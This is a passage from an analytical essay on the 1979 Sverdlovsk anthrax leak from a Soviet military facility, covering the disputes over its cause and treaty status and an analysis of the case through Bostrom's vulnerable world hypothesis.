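The American payoffs were probably different. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Matthew Meselson, who later led the Sverdlovsk investigation, recalls visiting the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in 1963. An officer told him that the United States made anthrax because it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson realized that the United States was better off if weapons of mass destruction stayed expensive, because other countries could also afford cheap ones. He later made this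 argument to his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

Meselson is describing his own success, and he admits that no one can ever be sure why such decisions are made. But his argument would explain what the United States did. If American biological weapons would mainly have encouraged other countries to copy them, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, then complying was better for the United States whether or not the Soviet Union cheated. The American payoffs in the table would then need to change so that complying is better in both rows.

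The United States did comply, but the Soviets could still have seen cheating as their best choice if they mistakenly believed that the Americans were probably cheating, or if they thought a secret monopoly was worth more than mutual disarmament.

The second belief seems to explain more. Leitenberg's slides list the chance of a unilateral advantage among the likely motives, and cite Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected and who considered signing the treaty a cynical deception. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff was attracted to weapons its enemies did not know about and so could not prepare for. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would take Western credit and technology for a while and continue its military programs, to gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s.

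The weapons would also have been a poor response to an American program. According to Leitenberg, no Soviet delivery system for them could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The Soviet Union could have used them to retaliate against American forces in Europe, but one would expect a government preoccupied with an American biological attack to want weapons that could reach the American mainland.

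The table also treats each country as a single player, which seriously oversimplifies the Soviet Union. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov benefited from the expansion whatever the Americans were doing, and the leadership got its estimate of *p* from military officials who benefited when the estimate was high. A state that gets its information this way can end up cheating even if its leaders would prefer disarmament.

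### Would the program have existed anyway?

Without Ovchinnikov, the Soviet Union would almost certainly still have had a biological weapons program, because it had run one, which included Compound 19, for about forty years before his memorandum. It is less clear whether the program would have expanded so much. The interviews suggest that he was its most important advocate, and few biologists had his access to Brezhnev. But the slides list three other scientists behind the 1971 memorandum, and they could have made a similar case without him, though perhaps later or less successfully.

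The difference would probably have been small for the people of Sverdlovsk, because Ovchinnikov's contribution was genetic engineering and the strain that caused the deaths there appeared to be an ordinary one.

The program would probably have survived without mistrust of the United States, though the evidence for this is only moderately strong. It began when there was hardly a rival program to fear, and the wish for an advantage would have remained. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, two of the officials in charge of the work advised President Yeltsin that Russia should continue it. They may still have distrusted the Americans, but by then it is more plausible that they were protecting their own institutions.

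Mistrust could have mattered more to the size of the program. Smirnov's critics had a good argument in 1969, and they might have won if everyone in the General Staff had known that the American program was over. Nobody without access to the Russian archives can say how close they came.

Inspections would have made the program much harder to maintain at its full size. They could have changed Soviet calculations by showing that the Americans had stopped and by making a Soviet advantage less likely to stay secret. They would therefore have helped whether the Soviet leadership was frightened or opportunistic.

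In November 1986, the Politburo began discussing what to do about its biological weapons because negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty, which Soviet officials expected to bring foreign visitors to their sites. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Politburo set an 18-month timetable for destroying all the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons. The BWC had not led to such a plan in its eleven years in force.

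But the Ministry of Defense and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, into 1990, and advanced research never stopped. The plan was to remove the most incriminating evidence while keeping the ability to make weapons. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials decided to keep concealing the program even after Pasechnik defected and began describing it to the British. Inspectors would probably have made the program smaller and better hidden, but might not have ended it.

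Shrinking the program, even without ending it, could have saved lives in Sverdlovsk. Large-scale anthrax production and munitions assembly in the middle of a city are harder to hide than a small research project in an ordinary laboratory. If inspectors could have entered military sites from 1975, the ministry would have had a strong reason to move or stop the work at Compound 19 before 1979. This is speculative, because the Soviet Union might have refused to join a treaty that allowed such visits. Until 1971, it had opposed even the British proposal for a separate biological weapons treaty.

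## How governments disputed what kind of event it was

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about what had happened at Compound 19, because the BWC gave nobody the right to inspect it. The Soviet Union said the outbreak was natural and came from people eating meat from animals with anthrax. The alternative was that spores had escaped from the compound by accident, during either defensive work such as vaccine testing or weapons production. Only an accident in weapons production implied that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

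In about 1982, American officials prepared a 15-page memorandum on what would count as a violation and how to bring formal charges, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). To prove a violation, the United States had to show both that the spores came from Compound 19 and that the compound held them for a forbidden purpose. Soviet officials could therefore abandon the meat story and still deny a violation by saying that the compound worked on vaccines.

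### The cover-up in the city

The Soviet authorities misled the people of Sverdlovsk before they misled anyone abroad. According to insiders, the crew at Compound 19 discovered the missing filter within hours. Yet the city's doctors worked without a diagnosis until bacteriologists confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the probable release. Officials then warned the public about meat, and the KGB later took the medical records.

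Other stories circulated. In October 1980 an observer in the city told the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that residents were still hearing that a gas explosion had killed 100 people. In 1982 another source described an explosion at a chemical factory.

The silence of the first nine days probably did more harm than the meat story. If the later estimate of the incubation period is right, half of the patients fell ill within about nine days of inhaling the spores, so perhaps half were already sick when doctors learned what they were treating. A warning on 2 or 3 April would have let doctors give antibiotics to people who still felt well. Nobody can say how many would have lived, because the officers may not have known how much had escaped or where the wind had taken it, and inhalational anthrax kills many patients even with good treatment.

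After the diagnosis, health officials handed out antibiotics and offered vaccine in roughly the right part of the city, while publicly blaming meat. But they organized much of this work around patients' homes and the clinics of one district. People who had only worked or trained there, like the five army reservists, would have been easier to miss, and a warning about meat gave them no reason to think they were in danger.

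American analysts overestimated the military's role in this response. Civilian hospitals treated the patients whom later investigators traced, and city fire brigades and police did much of the work in the streets. But the CIA thought the Soviets had relied almost exclusively on military forces, and counted this as evidence of a weapons accident. One of its reports even repeated a claim that the army had barred civilian doctors from treating the victims. The military was involved, since Alibek met army officers who had run a cleanup, but it seems to have left most of the medical work to doctors who lacked the information it had.

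### From rumor to accusation

The first public report appeared in October 1979, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. The CIA was cautious at first. On 15 October its analysts summarized the account of a Soviet émigré who had heard of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk. They considered this only one possible explanation, and thought it would be surprising if the Soviets were handling an agent for which they had no effective treatment or vaccine. They mentioned anthrax as a possibility but found too little evidence to blame the "unlawful storage of a BW agent". The DIA was equally cautious that month. The émigré's figure of 40 to 60 was closer to the known death toll than most later figures.

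Early in 1980 the émigré newspaper reported more details, including an explosion and about a thousand deaths, and large British and West German newspapers picked up the story. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov. This was better evidence than the rumors because it did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. If Ustinov did visit, it is hard to believe Alibek's claim that local officers kept the accident from the Ministry of Defense for long.

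The new evidence pointed to an emergency at a military site, but analysts had to infer what kind of work the site did. In March 1980 the DIA reasoned that so many infections required a significant release, and that peaceful medical research would not have involved so much anthrax. It could not confirm that the site produced weapons, but thought the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". The CIA called the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling".

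The Soviet news agency TASS replied on 24 March 1980 with an article called "A Germ of Lying". It attributed the outbreak to anthrax that occurred naturally in the region, and accused the United States of using the deaths to speed up the arms race, raise tensions and cast doubt on the BWC. Four days later the State Department told its embassy in Moscow that it rejected both the explanation and the charge of sabotaging disarmament. The department wanted confidential talks between the two countries' medical, public health and veterinary specialists.

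The following month, American diplomats considered what Moscow might gain from asking the World Health Organization (WHO) to investigate. They suspected that the Soviets wanted an inquiry on their own terms, with no foreign specialists allowed into Sverdlovsk.

TASS was right that anthrax was native to the region, and Washington did use the outbreak politically. Relations were already bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk one of its main charges against the Soviet Union. The meat story was still false, but people outside both governments had reason to be wary of what either said.

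In private, American officials remained less certain than the public accusations suggested. By October 1981, a working group of intelligence specialists saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still held anthrax for military use, but considered it only "possible" that they still had an active weapons program at Sverdlovsk.

### Why Matthew Meselson found the Soviet account plausible

Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation in Sverdlovsk, doubted the American case for much of the 1980s. He had campaigned for years for a ban on biological weapons, and the CIA asked him to examine its evidence, most of which came second-hand from Soviet doctors. The American analysts attributed the early deaths to inhaled spores and the later ones to contaminated meat, but Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the reports, which made him doubt the sources. An American professor who spoke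 fluent Russian and had been living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 also said he had noticed nothing unusual.

The analysts had included contaminated meat in their theory, along with a cloud, because the deaths continued for nearly two months. Like most specialists at the time, they assumed that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days, so they thought a single cloud could not explain the later cases. Anyone who shared that assumption had some reason to prefer the Soviet version, since contaminated meat alone was a simpler explanation than a cloud followed by contaminated meat.

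Another accusation made Meselson more suspicious of the intelligence agencies. The United States claimed that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain". In February 1982 a CIA estimate attributed thousands of deaths to such attacks. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found the charge unsubstantiated.

In September 1986, after talks with health officials in Moscow, Meselson met American officials in Washington. He told them that neither side had made its case. He doubted that a 1980 American study had been thorough. He was not satisfied with the Soviet explanation either, but he thought it "seemed to hang together" and wanted to test it. The State Department complained that he had not asked his hosts "tough questions".

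Meselson became more confident in the Soviet account after the Soviet physicians, whose visit he had arranged, presented it in the United States in April 1988. He called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. One point in its favor was that veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human deaths. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

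The CIA was not persuaded, and in a secret report of May 1988, subtitled "The Deception Continues", it criticized the Soviet explanation of why so many of the victims were men. The Soviet physicians said that the male head of a household always got the largest portion of meat, and that drinking had given many men ulcers or gastritis, which made them easier to infect. This is possible, but it looks invented to save the theory that contaminated meat caused the outbreak.

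Meselson was justified in saying that the American case was unproven, and he kept asking for an on-site investigation. But he was wrong to testify that the evidence favored the Soviet account, because the Soviet government, itself under suspicion, had selected the evidence he relied on. The pictures that Soviet officials showed Western visitors before 1992 included intestinal damage but no chest damage.

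He changed his mind when he obtained evidence that Moscow had not selected. In 1992 his team saw tissue slides from between the victims' lungs that showed damage typical of inhalational anthrax. Researchers had also rediscovered experiments from the 1950s in which inhaled spores took weeks to cause illness, so one cloud could explain the late cases. The map of the victims and the wind records then pointed to Compound 19 as the source.

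Wampler and Blanton write that Meselson came to accept the view long held by the intelligence community. He did accept its main conclusion, but his investigation also contradicted much of the American account. It found no sign of a second wave of cases from meat or of a death toll in the thousands, and insiders who later described the accident attributed it to a filter problem, not an explosion.

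### What William Patrick still rejected

By 1994 the two sides agreed on the source of the spores. But William Patrick, who had worked on biological weapons at Fort Detrick for more than thirty years, thought Meselson had badly underestimated the amount released. Patrick recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the figure of a gram or less. American specialists, relying on earlier studies of how such agents spread, thought pounds of spores must have escaped. The DIA had estimated up to 10 kg in 1986, and a US Army report of 1981 had suggested tens of kilograms.

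The dispute was also about the treaty, because a release of several kilograms would have pointed to weapons production. The Army's figure may have been too high because it was meant to explain a "large number of deaths", when unofficial American estimates reached 2,000. A calculation based on about 70 deaths would have given a smaller release, other things being equal. This does not prove Meselson's figure right, because it also depends on uncertain assumptions.

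The 1994 study left the legal question unanswered. Its abstract, reproduced in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, traces the outbreak to a "military microbiology facility" without mentioning weapons or the treaty. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Meselson called the study "definitive proof" of where the spores had come from, but an American diplomatic official said the formal treaty violation was still an open issue. The same story notes that American military spending on research into agents such as anthrax had grown sixfold during the 1980s, to $90 million a year, under the treaty's exception for defensive work. Compound 19 might conceivably have been doing something similar.

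### Proof for scientists and proof for governments

Meselson and the intelligence agencies had partly different aims. A scientist who publishes a conclusion is expected to show the evidence, rule out other explanations and let critics check the work. An intelligence analyst has to tell a government what is probably true before the evidence is complete, and often cannot reveal its sources. An analyst who thinks a rival is 80% likely to be breaking a treaty should say so, even though a scientist who was that sure of a result would normally keep working on it.

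The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A government that waits for scientific proof may leave its soldiers unprepared for a weapon that exists. But a false accusation could have discredited a treaty that was only a few years old and had no other means of enforcement. The yellow rain affair shows that false accusation was a real danger. Waiting was also dangerous, because the program that Pasechnik and Alibek later described was larger than even the Reagan administration had alleged.

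The agencies judged Sverdlovsk better than Meselson did in the 1980s. They gave weight to evidence he could not easily test, such as the activity around Compound 19, and to their existing suspicions about the site. Their method was less reliable on details. Several people who repeat the same rumor can look like several witnesses, which may be why the claim of an explosion stayed in American documents for so long. Because the evidence was secret, nobody outside the government could correct such errors.

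Meselson's standard took longer to meet, but meeting it eventually produced a public case that skeptics could check against weather records and gravestones, which the agencies could not provide. The agencies' 1980 judgment was probably a sound basis for demanding answers from Moscow, but it was not strong enough to convince people who had no reason to trust Washington.

### Yeltsin's admission and the army's denials

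Pressure for a new explanation also came from inside the Soviet Union. In August 1990 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published an article by Natalya Zenova that blamed a secret military facility and called for a legislative inquiry. CIA analysts thought Boris Yeltsin's long connection with Sverdlovsk might force the government to change its story. They also warned that the Soviets had recently been cleaning the facility, which might prevent a thorough investigation.

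Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, and he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush in private that the American accusations were correct. In an interview published in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* on 27 May, he said that the official conclusion was that a dog had spread the disease, but that the KGB had later admitted that "our military development was the cause". He said that the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, had told Ustinov to scrap the production facilities, but that the military had moved the work elsewhere. He told the interviewer that he had kept quiet for so long because nobody had asked him.

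Yeltsin's statement was important because it addressed what the site was for as well as where the anthrax came from. He spoke of military development and production facilities, which do not fit an accident in a vaccine laboratory. However, he was repeating what the KGB had told him, and he had something to gain by blaming the old Soviet institutions while he was seeking good relations with the West. Still, the admission embarrassed his own armed forces, and it agrees with defectors' accounts of the program and the records from Stepnogorsk.

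The legal documents Yeltsin signed were less explicit. A law of 4 April 1992 promised better pensions to the families of people who died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but its title gives no cause for the outbreak. A decree a week later committed Russia to observing the BWC. Wampler and Blanton wrote in 2001 that the survivors apparently never received the increased pensions.

The military did not accept Yeltsin's account. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the Defense Ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, told a newspaper that professionals laughed at the story. He said that carcasses of cows with anthrax had gone to a brick factory's furnace and that the chimney could have spread the spores. He also said that when he compared explanations with a computer model, sabotage meant to discredit the institute scored higher than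 a leak from the institute or a natural epidemic, but he did not explain how the model worked.

Some of his objections were wrong. He said people had fallen ill 50 km away while nobody on the base had. The investigators found the reverse, with sick animals but no human cases in the village 50 km away, and five of the dead living in Compound 19. He also said a single release would have produced all its cases within two or three days, but spores can lie dormant for longer than that.

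Yevstigneyev made one admission relevant to the treaty: a workshop at the site had built copies of small American biological bombs, which the military tested on an island in the Aral Sea. He said this was done well before 1979 to help the army detect and assess an attack, and that by 1979 the institute held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. A defensive program might conceivably copy a few enemy weapons for this purpose, but it would not need the large-scale production that the ministry had planned for the site. A few ampoules are also hard to reconcile with a building full of machinery that needed several filters to keep the exhaust clean.

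### The dispute today

The United States still accuses Russia of breaking the BWC. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) assessed that Russia maintains an offensive program, in violation of Article I, and has not met Article II's requirement to destroy or convert what it inherited from the Soviet Union. The department says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program, and it points to expensive renovations at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), where the Soviet program worked on viruses.

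The United States also objects to what Russia leaves out. BWC members are politically committed to exchanging information every year on their biodefense work and past offensive programs. Russia regularly reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefense research and has never disclosed its military sites or the testing there. Russian law also makes it a crime to reveal information about the Soviet program. The two governments did not discuss any of this in 2024, although the United States imposed further sanctions that year.

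Renovated buildings and incomplete declarations do not show that a country is making weapons, since a government could modernize an old institute for lawful defense and keep the work secret. The State Department presumably has classified evidence, which may be much stronger. Readers who cannot see it are in much the same position as readers of the American accusations in 1980, though the charge is more plausible now that the Soviet program is documented.

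Russia makes accusations of its own. In June 2026 its Defense Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), the ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied the pathogens behind plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases. The map alone is weak evidence of military work, because the BWC allows laboratories to study dangerous pathogens for peaceful purposes. It shows which pathogens a site handled but not the purpose of the work, and a vaccine laboratory at Compound 19 would have had the same weakness as evidence.

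An agreed system of inspections could help with both accusations, but the BWC's members have not created one. The working group they agreed to set up in 2022 met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026 for its last scheduled session. The Brussels Times reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the group that the treaty also has no permanent body to assess new science and technology.

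### Classifying an event when the suspect holds the evidence

Outside investigators worked out how the victims died because the Soviet state did not control all the evidence. The KGB took the hospital records, but two pathologists kept tissue samples, families remembered where their relatives had worked, and the airport had filed its wind readings. An accidental release that kills people outside the facility tends to leave such evidence, so persistent outside investigators have a fair chance of distinguishing it from a natural outbreak.

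Outsiders can establish that an accident happened much more easily than they can find out whether the work behind it was legal. The victims' bodies could not show what the spores were for. That evidence came from defectors, from a plant that ended up in independent Kazakhstan, and from Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had fallen out with the old security services. If the Soviet Union had survived and kept its secrets, outsiders might now be sure that spores had escaped from Compound 19 but still be arguing about whether it made weapons or vaccines.

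Secrecy is only weak evidence of guilt, because governments also hide lawful military work and embarrassing mistakes. A recent case in Siberia shows how little outsiders can conclude from it. On 2 October 2026 an employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute died of severe pneumonia, and Russian media reported that she had caught plague in a laboratory accident. The authorities denied both claims and said that tests had found no dangerous pathogens. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that they had nevertheless monitored nearly 200 of her contacts, and that a researcher at the institute with the same surname and initial had co-authored work on the plague bacterium earlier that year.

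These facts fit a laboratory infection, but they also fit an ordinary pneumonia, because a careful health service would have good reason to trace the contacts of any plague researcher who fell seriously ill. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) lists the lack of a confirmed diagnosis as a key uncertainty. WHO found no evidence of continuing spread, but it relied on information from the Russian authorities. Outsiders may be able to check part of that information over time, because pneumonic plague can pass from person to person and a hidden outbreak would probably produce more patients. But if the worker infected nobody, they may never learn what killed her unless Russia lets someone else examine the samples.

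## The case under Nick Bostrom's types of civilizational vulnerability

Accident, misuse and structural risk are ways of explaining a particular harm, such as the deaths in Sverdlovsk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, instead classified the kinds of technology that could devastate civilization and the conditions in the world that would let this happen. The paper does not discuss Sverdlovsk, but it covers biological weapons and accidents that happen under pressure from a rival.

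### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back in the urn. It has not drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball: if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, even ones that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way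 to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu combined killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

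He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Definition | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to use that ability | A nuclear power can strike first without fear of retaliation |
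| Type-2b | A great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation | Global warming, if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, so that discovering it leads by default to inadvertent devastation | A physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter |

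The definitions of Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b all assume that the world is still in the semi-anarchic default condition.

### Testing the Soviet program against each type

The Sverdlovsk release was far too small to fit any of these types. The world had about 4.4 billion people in 1979, so Bostrom's threshold would have been about 660 million deaths, or ten million times the known toll. Even if the anthrax had killed all 1.2 million people in the city, it would have reached less than 0.2% of the threshold. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so a single leak could not have grown much beyond the people and animals in the path of the cloud. We can still set the threshold aside and ask which type the situation most resembled.

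The program did not resemble **Type-1**, because only a large state could have run it. Individuals may still be able to get such weapons, though, since one employee could steal what a whole institute has made. Bostrom notes that controlling access to laboratories has become more important since 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must now assess whether employees are suitable, and federal agencies also vet those employees.

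**Type-2b** does not fit either. It requires many actors who each do a little damage, like drivers burning gasoline, whereas the spores in Sverdlovsk came from one plant.

The release seems to meet only part of the definition of **Type-0**. This is the only type whose definition mentions inadvertent harm, but the harm must also come from a hidden risk. The military, which ran the plant, knew that anthrax could escape and had installed the filters for that reason, though the risk was hidden from the people living nearby and perhaps partly from Party officials.

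The American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is closer to what Bostrom has in mind. Scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, who, like the victims in Sverdlovsk, happened to be downwind of a secret military project. Unlike the American scientists, the officers at Compound 19 understood their technology but failed to keep a filter in place.

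The Soviet program seems closest to Type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something enormously destructive. As far as anyone has shown, the Soviet Union never attacked anyone with the biological weapons it built, but Bostrom's discussion of a second nuclear example suggests that this is a weaker objection to the classification than it seems.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that scientists would have needed another ten years to settle the question. The leaders of the American project might have gone ahead anyway, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, it would have been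 an accident, since "nobody sought to cause a destructive event". Bostrom still counts this case as Type-2a, because the leaders' strategic situation gave them incentives to proceed despite the risk.

He therefore gives "inadvertent" a narrow meaning in the definition of Type-0. The disaster must come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, so the main actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate properly, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. In a footnote, Bostrom says that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a coordination failure, in which a leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

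By this reasoning, running a dangerous plant can count as Type-2a even if nobody uses the weapons. The Soviet state had strategic reasons to make anthrax, knew it could escape, and imposed the danger on people who had no say. The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed on paper that both would be better off without such weapons, so a failure of coordination is a reasonable explanation.

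The Soviet program still fits Type-2 only loosely. Bostrom says that Type-2 incentives would lead a wide range of normally motivated actors to take the damaging action, but the United States and Britain gave up their biological weapons despite facing a similar rivalry. The Soviet program was also driven in good part by hope of a secret advantage and by competition for research money, so its leaders had less excuse than people racing against Hitler.

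Rivalry did not require the military to make anthrax in the middle of a city, so Type-2a describes the program better than it describes the release.

### What if the agent had been contagious?

The same program worked with diseases that do spread between people, so a worse leak was possible. But contagion alone would not have brought such a leak close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. To reach it, a pandemic would have to kill a far larger share of humanity than the Spanish flu did. The plague infection that reached Moscow in the 1930s and the Aralsk smallpox outbreak of 1971 each killed three people before health officials contained them.

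How far a disease spreads also depends on the people exposed to it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen writes that whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on such things as how well people's immune systems already deal with it. He had previously thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology determined whether a simple recipe for catastrophe existed. The three people who died of smallpox in Aralsk were all unvaccinated. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination around 1980, after eradicating the disease, so far more people lack immunity to the virus today.

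An engineered pathogen is the most plausible route to a disaster much worse than the Sverdlovsk release. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that new technology has made possible biological disasters bad enough to derail civilization. Biopreparat was trying to engineer more effective pathogens, but this does not show that it ever had one that could kill 15% of humanity.

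Suppose that it had. Bostrom's hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, while a leak from any one laboratory in any one year would probably be unlikely. But small chances add up. If a system fails whenever any of its parts fails, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, the risk researcher David Manheim uses this formula to show why large interdependent systems can be fragile, but the formula applies equally well to laboratories.

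Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a devastating pandemic, an invented figure that is surely much too high for most laboratories. One laboratory would then have about a 2% chance of starting one over twenty years. The chance that at least one of forty laboratories would do so, forty being roughly the number of facilities Biopreparat had in total, is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. A catastrophe would be more likely than not, even though every director could honestly say that an accident at his own institute was unlikely.

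The same pathogen, leak and number of deaths could fall under different types, depending on why the laboratories were running the risk. If governments knew the danger and continued because they feared their rivals, it would be Type-2a. If the work was vaccine research that even fully cooperating governments would have approved, and nobody had noticed the danger, it would be closer to Type-0.

Type-1 vulnerability becomes relevant if such a pathogen becomes easier to make. Bostrom describes a "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, in which five semi-skilled people could in a year make an agent that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years in that world, because groups like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have already sought biological weapons. A state program could help create such a world by doing the difficult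 research first, even if it never leaked anything.

### Conditions and causes

Bostrom's Type-0, Type-1 and Type-2 vulnerabilities do not correspond exactly to accidents, misuse and structural risk. Those three categories concern what caused a harm, while Bostrom's types concern conditions in the world that make a harm likely. A disaster can easily have an accidental cause and happen under Type-2a conditions. Bostrom calls the burning atmosphere an accident, for example, and also puts it in Type-2a.

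A logbook entry might have saved the people of Sverdlovsk, but it would have left the world as vulnerable as before. Bostrom thinks that greater caution by one actor may not help much with a Type-2a vulnerability. In Sverdlovsk it would have helped a great deal, because the people in danger lived nearby. One government's caution is less useful against a pandemic that another government's laboratory could also start.

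Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, make a related distinction between a "threat", which is a direct chain of causes leading to harm, and a "risk", which is the conditions that make future harm possible. The missing filter was part of a direct chain, while the lack of inspections was a condition. Hobson and Corry worry that if governments treat conditions as urgently as threats, emergency measures will have no obvious stopping point, because nearly anything can be a condition of some future disaster. They consider Bostrom's paper the most dramatic example of this tendency.

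Bostrom's types also leave out things that mattered in Sverdlovsk. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters, risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. In Sverdlovsk, the anthrax was the hazard, the plant's poor safeguards were a vulnerability, and the exposure came from the city that had grown up around the plant.

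Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a large reduction in any one of them greatly reduces the risk. Moving production to Stepnogorsk reduced exposure without removing the hazard. Bostrom's typology understandably leaves out exposure of this kind, since moving a laboratory would not protect people from a pandemic that threatens the whole world. For a disaster the size of Sverdlovsk, however, the distance between the facility and the nearest neighborhood may matter more than anything in his typology.

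Manheim objects that the list of types is incomplete even for the largest disasters. He proposes a fifth possibility, in which civilization collapses without drawing a black ball because harmless and mixed technologies have made its systems too dependent on one another. A danger could therefore fit none of Bostrom's four types and still meet his threshold, although this fifth possibility does not describe a weapons plant very well.

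### Policing and inspections

Bostrom thinks that extremely effective policing inside each country and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate would together protect the world against most vulnerabilities. He leaves open whether the world should create either. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that alerts the authorities to suspicious behavior. Cremer and Kemp warn in *Democratising Risk* that research on existential risk can lead to dangerous remedies of this kind, and that governments might misuse its assumptions.

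The Soviet Union is a useful test of surveillance as a safeguard because its government watched its citizens unusually closely. That surveillance did nothing to stop the weapons program, since the state was running it. Bostrom acknowledges that perfect control within a country does not solve Type-2a problems, and that stronger domestic surveillance could make them worse.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, arguing that totalitarianism drives some people to want to destroy civilization. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. The Soviet weapons program offers little support for this claim, because the people who ran it seem to have been patriots and careerists, and none of them is known to have wanted to destroy civilization.

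Ćirković's other criticism, that the urn makes invention look random, fits the case better. If invention were random, people could deal with a dangerous technology only after it appeared. He would rather map possible technologies in advance and steer research away from the worst ones. Soviet leaders paid scientists to look for better biological weapons rather than coming across them by chance. A map might have helped outsiders anticipate this work, but it would also have helped Biopreparat.

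Bostrom's advice on biological weapons is more modest than his surveillance scheme. He says scientists should not work on such weapons, and governments should strengthen the BWC and favor technologies that help detect secret weapons programs. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, add that the treaty should have more money and the power to verify compliance. But they point out that states may be unable to design a trustworthy verification scheme for weapons that are easy to hide. Inspectors would have had a reasonable chance of noticing a factory built to make tons of anthrax, but would have much less chance of finding five people in a rented laboratory.

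## What the case shows about sorting risks by source

Accident, misuse and structural risk each describe part of what happened in Sverdlovsk, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use them to sort events. A critic could argue as follows:

1. A useful scheme puts each event in exactly one category.
2. The Sverdlovsk release meets the criteria for accident, misuse and structural risk.
3. The scheme is therefore not useful.

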